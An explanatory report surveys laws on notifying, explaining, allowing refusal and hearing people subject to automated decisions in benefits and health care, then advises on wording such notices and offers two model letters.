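In UK law, a decision now counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it. This test comes from the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, said in its guidance on AI and data protection, written before the change, that reviewers must weigh the system's recommendation against other information and must not apply it routinely. A caseworker who has two minutes per file would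 struggle to meet that standard.

The EU's AI Act sets duties for AI systems according to the risk they pose. Its notice rule covers systems that only assist with decisions about people as well as systems that make them, so a decision doesn't have to be "solely" automated for the rule to apply. The rule applies to a narrower range of software, however, and neither of this report's two running examples seems to qualify. The agency that divides a yearly income by 26 is following a rule that people wrote, and the Act's definition of AI leaves out software that only carries out such rules. The software that marks calcium on the woman's scan is AI, but it is also a medical device, which the Act deals with in Annex I. The notice rule covers only the uses listed in Annex III, which include deciding who is eligible for public benefits, reclaiming benefits and sorting emergency patients.

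Laws that define automated systems more broadly protect claimants better. The GDPR covers any automated processing of personal data. Canada's federal directive includes rule-based systems, and Australia's new privacy provision refers simply to a "computer program".

### Telling people beforehand

Article 13 of the GDPR requires an institution that collects data from someone to tell them at the time whether it will use the data for solely automated decisions. It must also give them meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. If the institution gets the data from another source, Article 14 allows it up to a month to provide this information. Article 14 applies to the claimant, whose income figure came from the tax office.

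The Court of Justice ruled on a similar situation in the 2015 *Bara* case, under the law that preceded the GDPR. The Romanian tax authority had passed people's declared incomes to the health insurance fund, which then demanded unpaid contributions from them. Nobody had told them about the transfer, which the two bodies had arranged in an unpublished agreement. The Court held that the people affected should have been told. Article 14 now has an exception where legislation expressly provides for obtaining the data and protects the person's interests. A benefits agency with a clear data-matching statute may therefore have no duty under Article 14 to tell the claimant about the match.

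In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legislation for SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government records to find possible benefit fraud. The court objected, among other things, that the legislation did not require the government to tell people that it had processed their data or had reported them as a risk. The court relied on the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, so a government can't avoid the problem just by finding an exception in the GDPR.

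The AI Act goes further than the GDPR by requiring notice even when a human makes the final decision. Under paragraph 11 of the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, an organisation that uses an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about people must inform them that they are subject to it. The paragraph specifies no wording or deadline and doesn't require the notice to include a question, so an agency could probably comply with a sentence on a claim form.

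Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law published in July postponed them. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the duties for Annex III systems now begin on 2 December 2027 and those for Annex I systems on 2 August 2028. Systems already in use before those dates are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. For systems intended for public authorities, both the supplier and the authority must comply by 2 August 2030. A benefits agency that installs an eligibility system in 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore wait until 2030 to tell claimants about it, and a private insurer that never redesigns an older system might never have to tell its claimants. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* attributes the delay to late technical standards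 and a need for more guidance.

Australia has chosen a weaker kind of notice. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by its Privacy Act must list in their privacy policies the kinds of decisions they make using computer programs and the kinds of personal information used. The rule covers decisions that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests, if a program makes the decision or does something substantially and directly related to making it. This helps journalists and regulators, who can read the policy and ask questions. But the claimant would have to look up the policy, and would learn only that the agency uses income data in decisions about payments. He wouldn't find out that it had done so in his case, or that it had assumed he earned the same amount every fortnight.

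Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to rate each automated system's impact on a four-level scale. For all but the lowest level, they must say in plain language, wherever people use the service, that an automated system will make or help make the decision.

In the United States, federal policy on notice has weakened. In 2024 the Biden administration instructed agencies to notify people when AI contributed to an adverse decision about them. In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced those instructions with memorandum M-25-21, which covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems, assess their impact, train the staff who use them and offer human review, but they no longer have a separate duty to notify people.

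From 1 January 2027, California's privacy regulations will require some businesses to notify people before using technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making about them in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and health care. The notice must explain what the technology is for, how it works, and what rights the person has. The regulations don't cover public agencies, because the consumer privacy law behind them applies to larger for-profit companies. The law also exempts medical information already protected by the state's medical confidentiality act or the federal health privacy law, so most hospital records fall outside the rules. Neither the claimant nor the woman with the calcium scan would normally get this notice.

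Other states have rules specifically for medicine. Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients. This appears to be the only one of these laws that clearly covers the woman's scan. California has a narrower rule, in force since January 2025, for clinics and hospitals that use generative AI to write messages about a patient's clinical information. The message must carry a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed it first. Neither law requires the doctor to ask the patient for a preference. A draft PATIENT AI Act appeared in October 2026, but as a draft it imposes no duties.

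### Explaining the decision afterwards

Anyone in the EU subject to a solely automated decision can also request meaningful information about its logic under Article 15 of the GDPR. The institution normally has a month to reply, but can take two more months if the request is complex.

For years lawyers disagreed about how much detail this required. The Court of Justice settled much of the argument in February 2025, in a case about a mobile phone contract that would have cost 10 euros a month. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) explains that an Austrian operator refused the customer because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had used an automated assessment to judge her finances insufficient. An Austrian court had already found that the company gave her too little information. The court responsible for enforcing that decision then asked the Court of Justice what the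 company had to provide.

The company must describe the procedure and principles it applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Giving her the algorithm isn't enough, because she couldn't make sense of it. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how much a change in their data would have altered the result. The explanation must also be concise and easily accessible, according to the passage quoted by the German data protection site datenschutz notizen.

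For the man with the supposed overpayment, an explanation of this kind could fit in a few lines. The agency would say that it took his yearly income of 13,000 from the tax office, divided it by 26, and compared the resulting 500 per fortnight with the zero he declared. It would add that he owes nothing if he earned the whole amount in the 13 fortnights before he claimed, so he would know which fact to prove. An explanation that listed only "income data" and "benefit declarations" would be accurate but would leave him as confused as before.

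Institutions often answer such requests by saying that the method is a trade secret, but the Court didn't let them decide that for themselves. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's data, it has to give the material to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. Member states can't have a rule that normally denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake. This matters to public agencies too, many of which buy their software from companies that want to keep it confidential.

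The AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can ask for one if an institution bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The institution must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

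Researchers at AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, argue that this right may have limited practical impact because the GDPR contains a similar one. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. But it is uncertain whether the GDPR right applies when a caseworker takes a real part in the decision, as happens at many benefits agencies, and Article 86 should help there. Delay is a bigger limitation than this overlap. In the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), a set of slides for member states on the then-proposed delay to the high-risk rules, the European Commission said that Article 86 might already apply on paper but would have no practical effect until those rules began. For Annex III systems, that now means December 2027 at the earliest.

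The European consumer organisation BEUC says in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. The Dutch data protection authority published draft guidance on explaining automated decisions in April 2026. Neither document binds a court, but a regulator's guidance usually shows what the regulator will look for when someone complains.

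Elsewhere, institutions must sometimes explain without waiting for a request. Canadian federal departments have to give people a meaningful explanation of how and why a decision was made. In Colorado, under SB 26-189, people must receive a notice within 30 days of an adverse outcome, although litigation is delaying enforcement. In California, by contrast, a person who asks a business how it used automated technology in a decision about them should get an answer within 45 days, or 90 if the business extends the deadline. Whether an explanation is automatic or on request probably matters more than it seems, because someone who doesn't know that software was involved has no reason to ask.

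### Letting people refuse

Although Article 22 of the GDPR refers to a right, lawyers and the Court of Justice read it as a ban with exceptions. *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a guide by the German lawyer Thomas Helbing, describes it as a prohibition in principle. This reading protects people who do nothing. If Article 22 gave only a right to object, an institution could automate every decision and wait for complaints.

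The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists three exceptions that allow an institution to make a solely automated decision: a contract with the person makes it necessary, EU or national law authorises it, or the person expressly consents. Public agencies mostly rely on authorising legislation, so they don't need the claimant's consent. They would have trouble relying on consent anyway, because the GDPR requires it to be freely given, and someone who needs a benefit to pay the rent isn't in a position to refuse.

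The rules are stricter for health data, which can be used for a solely automated decision only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. A hospital in the EU that wanted software to put patients on a treatment list without a doctor's involvement would therefore have to ask them first, unless such a law existed. This is one of the few cases where the newer laws require an institution to ask before it decides. Hospitals rarely face this duty, because a doctor almost always makes the decision.

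Article 21 of the GDPR also gives people a general right to object, which people overlook because it isn't specifically about automation. If an institution processes someone's data for a public task or its own legitimate interests, the person can object on grounds relating to their particular situation. The institution must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. It must draw people's attention to this right by the time it first communicates with them. A claimant with very irregular earnings could use the right to argue that an agency shouldn't apply yearly averages to him, although the agency would probably reply that recovering public money is a compelling reason to continue.

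The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in November 2025. The campaign network EDRi (2026) says the proposal would move the provision away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. That change appeared to be missing from an early compromise text among member states, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The position would also simplify how organisations deal with excessive requests and with information duties in some low-risk situations (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*). Talks with the European Parliament will start once it has agreed its own position. The existing rules remain fully in force in the meantime (NautaDutilh, *The Digital Omnibus*).

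UK organisations can now make solely automated decisions with significant effects for most purposes, as long as they provide safeguards afterwards. The old restriction still applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, which need explicit consent or a legal basis involving substantial public interest. It therefore covers a benefits decision that uses a medical assessment, but no longer covers one that uses only income figures.

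California allows businesses to use automated technology for significant decisions, but they must either let people opt out or let them appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the result. Many businesses will probably offer the appeal, because relatively few people are likely to use it and the business can keep a single process for everyone else. Unlike an opt-out, which prevents the automated decision, an appeal comes after the loan or the job has gone to someone else.

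No major jurisdiction gives patients a general right to refuse AI that supports a doctor. In *The right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning by artificial intelligence* (2020), the philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue that patients should have one, for three reasons. Doctors help patients form and act on their own preferences, which an AI system might not do. AI systems can be biased and opaque. And patients may reasonably worry about how the spread of AI will affect society, even if the tool works well for them. Ploug and colleagues have since also argued for rights to consent and to a second opinion, which Ploug and Holm say another independent AI system could sometimes provide.

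They prefer such rights to regulation based on risk. They worry that under laws like the AI Act, regulators check whether a product is acceptably safe for patients in general, and once it passes, the individual patient has no say. A woman who belongs to a group that was rare in the training data, or who cares far more than most about avoiding false alarms, may have good reasons to object to a product that is safe on average.

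One argument against asking patients for consent is that refusing could harm them. In the CoDoC breast screening study described earlier, readers and software together found more cancers than readers alone. If that held in practice, a woman who refused the software would face a higher chance of a missed cancer. Hospitals would also have to run a separate human-only route, which would make other patients wait longer. Sometimes no such route exists because the software is built into the scanner. And as the philosopher Joshua Hatherley argues about disclosure, a hospital shouldn't use a consent form to pass on the risk of a tool that isn't safe enough.

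These objections are strongest against a right to refuse any AI and against asking for consent to each tool separately. They are much weaker against a right to a second opinion, because few patients would request one, those who did would ask after getting a result, and many health systems already let patients ask another doctor to look at their case. A right to refuse also seems reasonable where the software would replace the doctor's judgment, and European law already takes roughly this approach for health data.

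### Hearing the person after the decision

When Article 22 of the GDPR allows a solely automated decision based on consent or a contract, the institution must at least let the person get a human to intervene, express their point of view and contest the result. If legislation authorises the decision, that legislation must provide suitable safeguards. The article doesn't specify when the person can express a view, so an institution can decide first, send the letter and then take complaints. Most will find this cheaper than contacting everyone in advance.

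The UK provisions more clearly concern what happens after a decision. Organisations must give people information about decisions made about them, and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Canadian departments must tell people what recourse they have, and a human must make the final decision at the two highest impact levels. US federal agencies must give people affected by high-impact AI a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate", which leaves agencies considerable discretion.

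Quebec's privacy law requires organisations to tell a person about a fully automated decision no later than when they announce the decision, and to give them the chance to submit observations to a member of staff who can review it. A careful organisation could send the notice early and collect the observations before acting, but the law doesn't require this.

Health insurance rules in the United States tend to rely on professionals. Since January 2025, California has barred health plans from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A physician or another qualified professional must make that decision and consider the patient's own clinical circumstances. The law addresses the worry that software will refuse care based on group averages. It doesn't require the reviewer to contact the patient, who may know about a failed earlier treatment that isn't in the insurer's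 file.

### Laws that require asking first

The strongest duty to hear people before a decision takes effect predates these laws. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court reviewed New York City's procedure for ending welfare payments. The city gave recipients seven days' notice with reasons and let them reply in writing, but offered a full hearing only after payments had stopped. The Court held that the Constitution required a hearing beforehand, because someone wrongly cut off could be left without the means to live while contesting the decision.

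The Court considered written replies unrealistic for most recipients, who often lacked the education to write effectively and couldn't get professional help. Written replies also prevented them from adjusting their argument to whatever seemed to concern the decision-maker. The Court therefore required that recipients be able to appear in person, present evidence and question the witnesses against them before an impartial official. The claimant in the overpayment example might spend a page of a letter insisting that he never lied, when a short conversation could show him that the dispute is about when he earned the money.

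Six years later the Court limited the ruling. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), Eldridge had lost his disability benefit without first getting an oral hearing. The Court weighed his interest in the payments, the risk of a mistake and the likely value of extra procedure, and the burden on the government. These correspond closely to the terms of the formula in the previous section: the loss if an error stands, the chance of an error, the chance that a reply corrects it, and the burden of asking. The Court decided that an oral hearing could wait, partly because disability decisions rested on medical reports and partly because the benefit didn't depend on financial need. But the agency had sent Eldridge its tentative conclusion and its reasons, and he had been able to answer in writing before the payments stopped.

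Federal rules apply these principles by setting deadlines. A state that wants to end or reduce someone's Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, must normally send notice at least 10 days before it acts. If the person requests a hearing in that time, coverage generally continues until the decision. When the state has evidence of probable fraud, it can shorten the notice to five days, but it should first verify the facts through another source if possible.

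The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 fits the overpayment example almost exactly. It covers federal benefit agencies that compare sets of computer records to check eligibility or recover payments. Before an agency can reduce, stop or finally deny a payment because of a match, it must normally verify the information independently, including, where relevant, the period in which the person actually had the income. It must also send the person its findings, explain how to contest them and wait for the response period to end, which is 30 days if no other rule sets it. An agency that followed this procedure couldn't treat 13,000 a year as 500 a fortnight, because it would have to establish when the man was paid. The law applies only to the matches it defines, not to risk scores in general.

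Under section 28 of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, an authority must let people comment on the relevant facts before it issues a decision that interferes with their rights. But it may skip this step when it issues decisions with the help of automatic equipment. The exception dates from the 1970s, when the typical automated decision was a routine notice printed in large numbers. It now seems misplaced, since people whose cases are processed by software without an official looking at them have the most need to be asked. German social benefits law has its own hearing rule without this exception, so benefit claimants are better protected than the general statute suggests.

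Under laws like these, a public agency usually has a firmer duty to ask a claimant about a fact than a hospital has to ask a patient about software. A doctor does need the woman's consent before giving her a statin, but that duty comes from ordinary medical law and would be the same if a radiologist had spotted the calcium. The AI rules described here do not require a hospital to ask how she weighs false alarms against missed disease before it sets the threshold for flagging her scan.

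### Duties and dates

| Jurisdiction and rule | Trigger | Duty | Deadline | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR Articles 13 and 14 | Solely automated decision with significant effects | Tell the person about its use, logic and consequences | On collecting the data; up to one month if the data come from elsewhere | May 2018 |
| EU: GDPR Article 15 | The same, when the person asks | Explain the logic in a form the person can use to contest the result | One month, plus two if complex | May 2018 |
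| EU: GDPR Article 22 | The same | Don't decide this way without a contract, law or explicit consent; provide safeguards | None stated | May 2018 |
| EU: AI Act Article 26(11) | Annex III system makes or assists decisions | Inform the person | None stated | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2030 for older systems for public authorities |
| EU: AI Act Article 86 | Adverse decision based on an Annex III system, when the person asks | Explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision | None stated | In practice, as for Article 26(11) |
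| UK: Articles 22A to 22D | Significant decision with no meaningful human involvement | Inform, take representations, allow human intervention and contest | None stated in these articles | February 2026 |
| Australia: Privacy Act | Program makes or substantially contributes to a significant decision | Describe such decisions in the privacy policy | None for individuals | 10 December 2026 |
| Canada: Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal department's system makes or supports a decision | Give notice above the lowest impact level; explain; state recourse | Notice before the decision | April 2020 for full compliance |
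| Germany: Administrative Procedure Act, section 28 | Decision that interferes with rights | Let the person comment on the facts, except where automatic equipment issues the decision | Before the decision | 1977 |
| US: *Goldberg v. Kelly* | Ending need-based welfare payments | Offer a hearing in person | Before payments stop | 1970 |
| US: Medicaid notice rules | Ending or reducing coverage | Give reasons and offer a hearing | Usually 10 days before; 5 for probable fraud | In force |
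| US: Computer Matching Act | Federal benefit agency acts on a records match | Normally verify; send findings and let the person contest | 30 days if no other period applies | 1988 law |
| US: memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agency uses high-impact AI | Offer human review and appeal when appropriate | "Timely" | April 2026 for compliance |
| California: privacy regulations | Business replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in a significant decision | Give notice before use; offer an opt-out or a human appeal | 45 days to answer access requests and appeals, extendable to 90 | 1 January 2027 |
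| California: patient messages | Generative AI writes clinical messages that no licensed provider reviews | Include a disclaimer and a way to reach a human | With the message | January 2025 |
| California: coverage decisions | Health plan uses AI to review medical necessity | Have a qualified professional decide | Before a refusal | January 2025 |
| Texas: diagnostic AI | Practitioner uses AI for diagnosis | Disclose this to the patient | None stated | September 2025 |
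| Colorado: SB 26-189 | Adverse outcome from a covered automated decision | Notify the person | 30 days after the outcome | Litigation is holding up enforcement |

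## How to write the notice and the question

Most of these laws require a notice but don't supply its wording, so the hospital or agency has to write it. The notice has to tell readers what the system found, how sure the institution is, what will happen next, what they can choose, what will happen if they don't reply, how and by when to reply, and whom to call.

### What the system found

A letter should open with the finding and tie it to something the reader remembers. "You had a chest scan in May 2022 because of a cough" lets the woman know which scan the letter is about before she reads the word "calcium". The claimant's letter can open with the two income records that don't match.

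Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, suggests telling patients the recommendation, the confidence behind it in practical terms, known weaknesses for particular groups, and the alternatives. Ankolekar warns that too much technical detail can overload patients, who then leave the decision to the doctor. In the paper's example, a radiologist's software gives a lung nodule an 87% chance of being cancer and marks the part of the image that mattered. Her patient asks why the computer thinks so, and she can't answer, because the marking shows where the software focused but not how it interpreted that spot. A letter that claims to give the software's reasons may therefore be wrong.

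The notice and the question have to be short. *Risky business* (Walsh, McKillop and colleagues, 2021) reviews research on telling patients the results of predictive models. One tool in the review estimated cancer risk in the waiting room and printed up to three messages averaging 125 words, in everyday language, as topics to raise with the doctor. Most patients reported that the printout started that conversation. The evidence is thin, though. The review's search in late 2019 found only ten eligible studies, one of which measured clinical outcomes.

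### Saying that software played a part

In a Sacred Heart University poll of 1,500 US adults, reported in TechTarget's *Consumers turn to AI to fill in healthcare experience gaps*, 88% wanted providers to disclose any use of AI in their care and 86% wanted a plain explanation.

Surveys agree less on how people feel once they do know. Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026) reports that 60% of US adults are uncomfortable with AI in their own care for tasks like diagnosis and treatment. In a West Health-Gallup survey of 5,330 adults two weeks later, 56% said they would be comfortable with AI making such decisions if their doctor could override them, but only 9% would accept it without a doctor's review (Thompson, *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*, 2026). The most likely reason for the gap is that Gallup's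 question mentioned the override. Pew's own results support this explanation, since 60% were open to AI analysing scans if a human did the final review, compared with 6% if no human did.

*Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (Zhu, Stroud and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the Mayo Clinic, tested which facts matter most. The researchers asked 340 US volunteers to imagine that their doctor had recommended a smartwatch that detects an irregular heartbeat. Each volunteer compared 16 pairs of invented labels for the watch and chose, from each pair, the watch they would trust more and the watch they would be more likely to use. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each fact changed the chance that a volunteer picked a watch.

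| Item on the label | Trust | Willingness to use |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory approval | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| High rather than low accuracy | +16.6 | +14.9 |
| Checks by a clinician | +15.5 | +17.9 |
| Benefit over usual care | +14.1 | +15.6 |
| Data sharing only if the patient opts in | +9.0 | +10.9 |
| Endorsement by medical experts | +7.3 | +9.0 |
| External rather than internal testing | +2.8 | +3.6 |
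| Proactive rather than reactive safety audits | No clear effect | No clear effect |

In a second experiment, the volunteers rated labels one at a time. Of the items tested, only a line about a clinician's checks made them more likely to find the label helpful in deciding whether to use the watch. It also made them less likely to want a second opinion. "A doctor has reviewed this" will reassure the reader even if the doctor spent only ten seconds on the scan. Ankolekar cites a study in which wrong AI suggestions made radiologists of all experience levels more likely to misread mammograms. The writer should therefore find out what the review consists of before mentioning it in the letter.

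The labels may also help least the people who have the most trouble with letters. Regulatory approval raised willingness to use the watch by 19.9 points among volunteers who read health information easily, and by 5.8 points among those who did not. Only four of the 328 volunteers who reported their education had stopped at high school or earlier.

*Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* (Stroud, Minteer and colleagues, 2025) reports on online focus groups held with 42 patients in late 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Participants wanted to know a tool's purpose, who made it, what it would cost them and whether it had been tested on people like them. They often wanted to hear this from their own doctor, and several wanted to hear it before or during the use of a riskier tool. Although 33 of the 42 thought AI tools needed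 labels, some expected labels to confuse people or oversimplify. Some participants wanted to give consent every time, some once, and some not at all.

All of these findings are about what people said they preferred, not what they did. Nobody in the label study had to wear the watch, and nobody in the surveys had a scan result in hand. The findings can help a writer choose which facts to include, but they can't be used to predict how many people will open the letter, answer it or turn down the software. For most notices, one sentence on what the software did and who checked it is enough.

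### How sure the institution is

Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 patients with a stored chest scan have heavy calcium in their heart arteries, and that the software catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 4% of everyone else (all figures in this passage are invented). The software then flags 45 of the 50 people who have heavy calcium and 38 of the 950 who don't, so 45 of the 83 flagged patients, a little over half, have it. If a letter tells a flagged patient that the software "detects 90% of cases", she will probably conclude that she has a 90% chance of heavy calcium.

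Counts like these, which follow one group of people throughout, are called *natural frequencies*. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences*, gave 48 physicians problems of this kind. The physicians got 10% right with percentages and 46% right with natural frequencies. A Cochrane review by Akl and colleagues (2011), *Using alternative statistical formats for presenting risks and risk reductions*, found the same advantage for health professionals and the public across several studies.

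*Communicating Data About the Benefits and Harms of Treatment* (Woloshin and Schwartz, 2011) reports a randomised trial in which plain percentages did slightly better than counts at describing what a drug does. The difference probably lies in the task. Natural frequencies help when a reader would otherwise have to combine a test's error rate with the rarity of a disease, whereas "12%" is easy enough to read alone. If a radiologist checks every flag before the letters go out, the hospital can leave out the detection rate.

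The choice between relative and absolute risk matters more for the woman's letter. *Relative risk* compares one risk with another, while *absolute risk* is the chance that something will happen. The table shows the same invented findings both ways.

| Finding | Version that misleads | Version that helps |
|---|---|---|
| What a flag means | "The software detects 90% of cases." | "Of 83 people the software flags, 45 have heavy calcium and 38 don't." |
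| What a statin does | "A statin cuts your risk by 25%." | "Of 100 people like you, about 12 will have a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. If all 100 took a statin, about 9 would." |

A quarter of 12 is 3, so both statin sentences are true. The second also lets her see that 97 of the 100 would have the same outcome with or without the pill. Akl and colleagues found that people perceive a benefit as larger, and find it more persuasive, when they read it as a relative reduction. None of the comparisons in their review measured behaviour.

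In 1995, British regulators warned that newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of a dangerous blood clot. The increase was from about 1 in 7,000 to 2 in 7,000, but many women stopped taking the pill. *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* (Gigerenzer et al., 2007) cites an estimate of 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year.

People may also start out badly misjudging their own risk. Walsh and colleagues describe a study of 95 people with type 2 diabetes, who put their risk of heart disease or stroke at 2 to 30 times the calculated level. A risk calculator, simple charts and a talk with a nurse corrected this. In another study in the review, 25 patients who thought aloud while using heart-risk calculators needed a reference point to make sense of a score, so the woman's letter could add the risk for people her age without calcium. A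 third study found that grids of small figures helped stroke patients and their relatives grasp probabilities, but that people under great stress struggle to take in risks at all, which is a reason to offer a phone call with any alarming letter.

Clear figures don't necessarily change what people do. In a newer trial, researchers gave 1,111 US patients a decision aid about bowel cancer screening that was either generic or included their own risk. Wong and Su (2025), in *Personalized risk messages may not increase colorectal cancer screening uptake*, report that 36.8% of the personalised group and 41.0% of the generic group were screened within six months, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Stool tests did increase with some combinations of messages at one of the two health systems, but that result comes from only part of the trial and needs repeating.

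The claimant's letter needs no probability, only the agency's assumption: "We spread your yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. This may be wrong."

### What happens next and what the person may choose

After the finding, the notice should say whether anything has already started. It should tell the woman that nobody has prescribed anything, and the claimant that nobody has decided he owes money. It should then list the choices, including doing nothing.

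Where the choice depends on values, as with the statin, a hospital can borrow from *patient decision aids*. These are leaflets, videos or web pages that set out the options with their benefits and harms and help people work out what matters to them. *The Meaning of Screening*, an article about a game that teaches people about prenatal screening, summarises the main results of the 2024 edition of the Cochrane review on these aids, which pooled 209 randomised trials with more than 107,000 participants. People who used an aid scored about 12 points higher on a 100-point knowledge scale. They were also 1.94 times as likely to judge their risks accurately and about 1.75 times as likely to choose in line with their own values. The review found no sign that the aids increased anxiety or regret.

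Knowing more doesn't push people towards treatment or testing. *Improving Breast Cancer Outcomes by Enhanced Activities in Early Detection and Diagnosis*, a 2026 review of reviews, found that decision aids greatly improved knowledge of cancer risks and screening. Their effect on screening uptake was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect (odds ratio 0.87, range 0.67 to 1.13). This may disappoint a hospital that wants more people on statins, but it is what one would expect if the aids let people make up their own minds. Walsh and colleagues report a similar result from a trial in which health workers wrote to and telephoned people who were eligible for a statin but not taking one. More of them discussed cholesterol treatment with their doctors, but most of those discussions ended without a prescription, and cholesterol levels a year later were no better.

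A letter is too short for a whole decision aid, but it can enclose one page with the options side by side and include a question that helps the reader think, such as "Which would bother you more: taking a daily pill you may not need, or having a heart attack that a pill might have prevented?" This question mentions a downside of each choice, so it doesn't steer the reader as "Do you want to protect your heart?" would.

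The form should let the claimant send proof of when he worked, accept the agency's figure, object to its method, or ask for help.

### Silence, deadlines and replies

The sender should state what will happen if the person doesn't reply, in a separate, plain sentence near the request. "If we don't hear from you by Friday 18 December, we will phone you" is better than "Failure to respond may affect your case", which frightens the reader without explaining what will happen. If an accurate sentence sounds harsh, such as "If you don't reply, we will take 200 a month from your benefit", the agency should change what happens by default rather than soften the wording.

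A deadline should be given as a date with its weekday. "Within 14 days of the date of this letter" makes the reader find the letter's date and count forward, and the letter may have taken a week to arrive. The time allowed should also fit the task. The woman can decide about an appointment in two weeks, but the claimant may have to get payslips from a firm that no longer employs him. Four to six weeks seems reasonable for that, with more time on request and no need to give a reason. Some laws set a minimum, as the previous section explains.

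The letter should name the team that handles the case and give its hours, a reference number and a way to get an interpreter. Whoever answers the phone must be able to see the file and record a reply. One participant in Stroud and colleagues' study wanted to know about AI use mainly to know whom to contact if something went wrong.

People should be able to give the same answers on paper, by phone or online. The paper form should have tick boxes and a blank space for anything the boxes miss, and it should come with a prepaid envelope. On the phone, staff should ask the questions on the form, read the answers back and post a copy. Online, people should be able to open the form with a code from the letter, without an account, submit a phone photo of a payslip, and get a receipt. A letter that asks for pay records can look like a scam, so the agency should encourage people to look up its number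 themselves before they reply.

### When a notice does harm

Since September 2024, US mammography clinics have had to tell every patient whether her breast tissue is dense, as it is in roughly half of women over 40. The federal notice for women with dense tissue says that density makes cancer harder to see and raises the risk of developing it. It adds that further imaging may help some people, and tells the woman to talk to her health care provider. It doesn't say how much the risk rises or who benefits from further imaging. Many states already had their own notices, and Kressin, Gunn and Battaglia (2016), in *Content, Readability, and Understandability of Dense Breast Notifications by State*, found that some needed only a seventh-grade reading level, while others were too hard for many college graduates.

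In January 2026, the medical news site that published Wong and Su's summary reported that breast density notices were linked to more anxiety and confusion. The best evidence comes from an Australian trial, in which Nickel and colleagues randomly assigned women with dense breasts in Queensland's screening programme to ordinary care or to notification with written or video information. Notified women reported more anxiety and confusion than the others and felt no better informed. They had received an explanation, so poor wording can't be the whole reason. More likely, the notice worried them without offering a clear next step. Users of decision aids, who showed no increase in anxiety, already had a choice to make.

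Some of Stroud and colleagues' participants feared the same thing from AI, and wanted an alert only if it had found something serious enough to treat. Before a hospital lets software report every faint speck of calcium, the hospital should be able to say what a patient could do about each kind of finding. If the patient could do nothing about a finding, a letter reporting it will probably do more harm than good.

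### Two model notices

Both notices use invented names, numbers and dates. In a real letter, the risk figures would have to come from a calculator tested on similar patients.

**A patient risk flag**

| Line in the letter | What it does |
|---|---|
| You had a chest scan at Northfield Hospital in May 2022 because of a cough. We looked at it again this year and found calcium in the arteries that feed your heart. | Gives the finding and ties it to an event she remembers |
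| Software picked out your scan. A radiologist, Dr Osei, then looked at it and agreed. | Discloses the software and the human check |
| Calcium is a sign of artery disease. You don't need emergency care for it, but call an ambulance if you have chest pain. | Sets the level of urgency |
| Of 100 people with results like yours, about 12 will have a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years, and 88 won't. If all 100 took a statin, a daily pill, about 9 would. | States absolute risk, with one group of 100 throughout |
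| You can book a visit to talk about a statin, ask us questions first, or tell us you don't want to take this further. | Sets out the choices, including refusal |
| Please tell us if you take a statin now, or stopped one because of side effects. | Asks for a fact that the hospital may lack |
| If we don't hear from you by Friday 18 December, a nurse will phone you. We won't start any treatment unless you agree. | States the deadline and the default on silence |
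| Call the heart clinic nurses on 555-0142, weekdays 8 to 6. We have interpreters. You can also post the form back free of charge, or use code 4471 on our website. | Says whom to call and how to reply |

**A disputed income record**

| Line in the letter | What it does |
|---|---|
| We need to check your income for 2025. We have not decided that you owe us any money. | Says where the case stands before the reader can panic |
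| The tax office told us that you earned 13,000 in 2025. You told us that you earned nothing while you were claiming, from July to December. | Names both records, so that he can see the mismatch |
| Our computer system assumed that you earned the same amount every fortnight: 500. This may be wrong. | Exposes the assumption |
| If you earned all the money before you claimed, you owe nothing. | Tells him which fact would settle it |
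| Please tell us when you earned it. Send payslips or bank statements. If you have neither, give us your employer's name and we will ask for the records. | Makes the request and limits the burden of proof |
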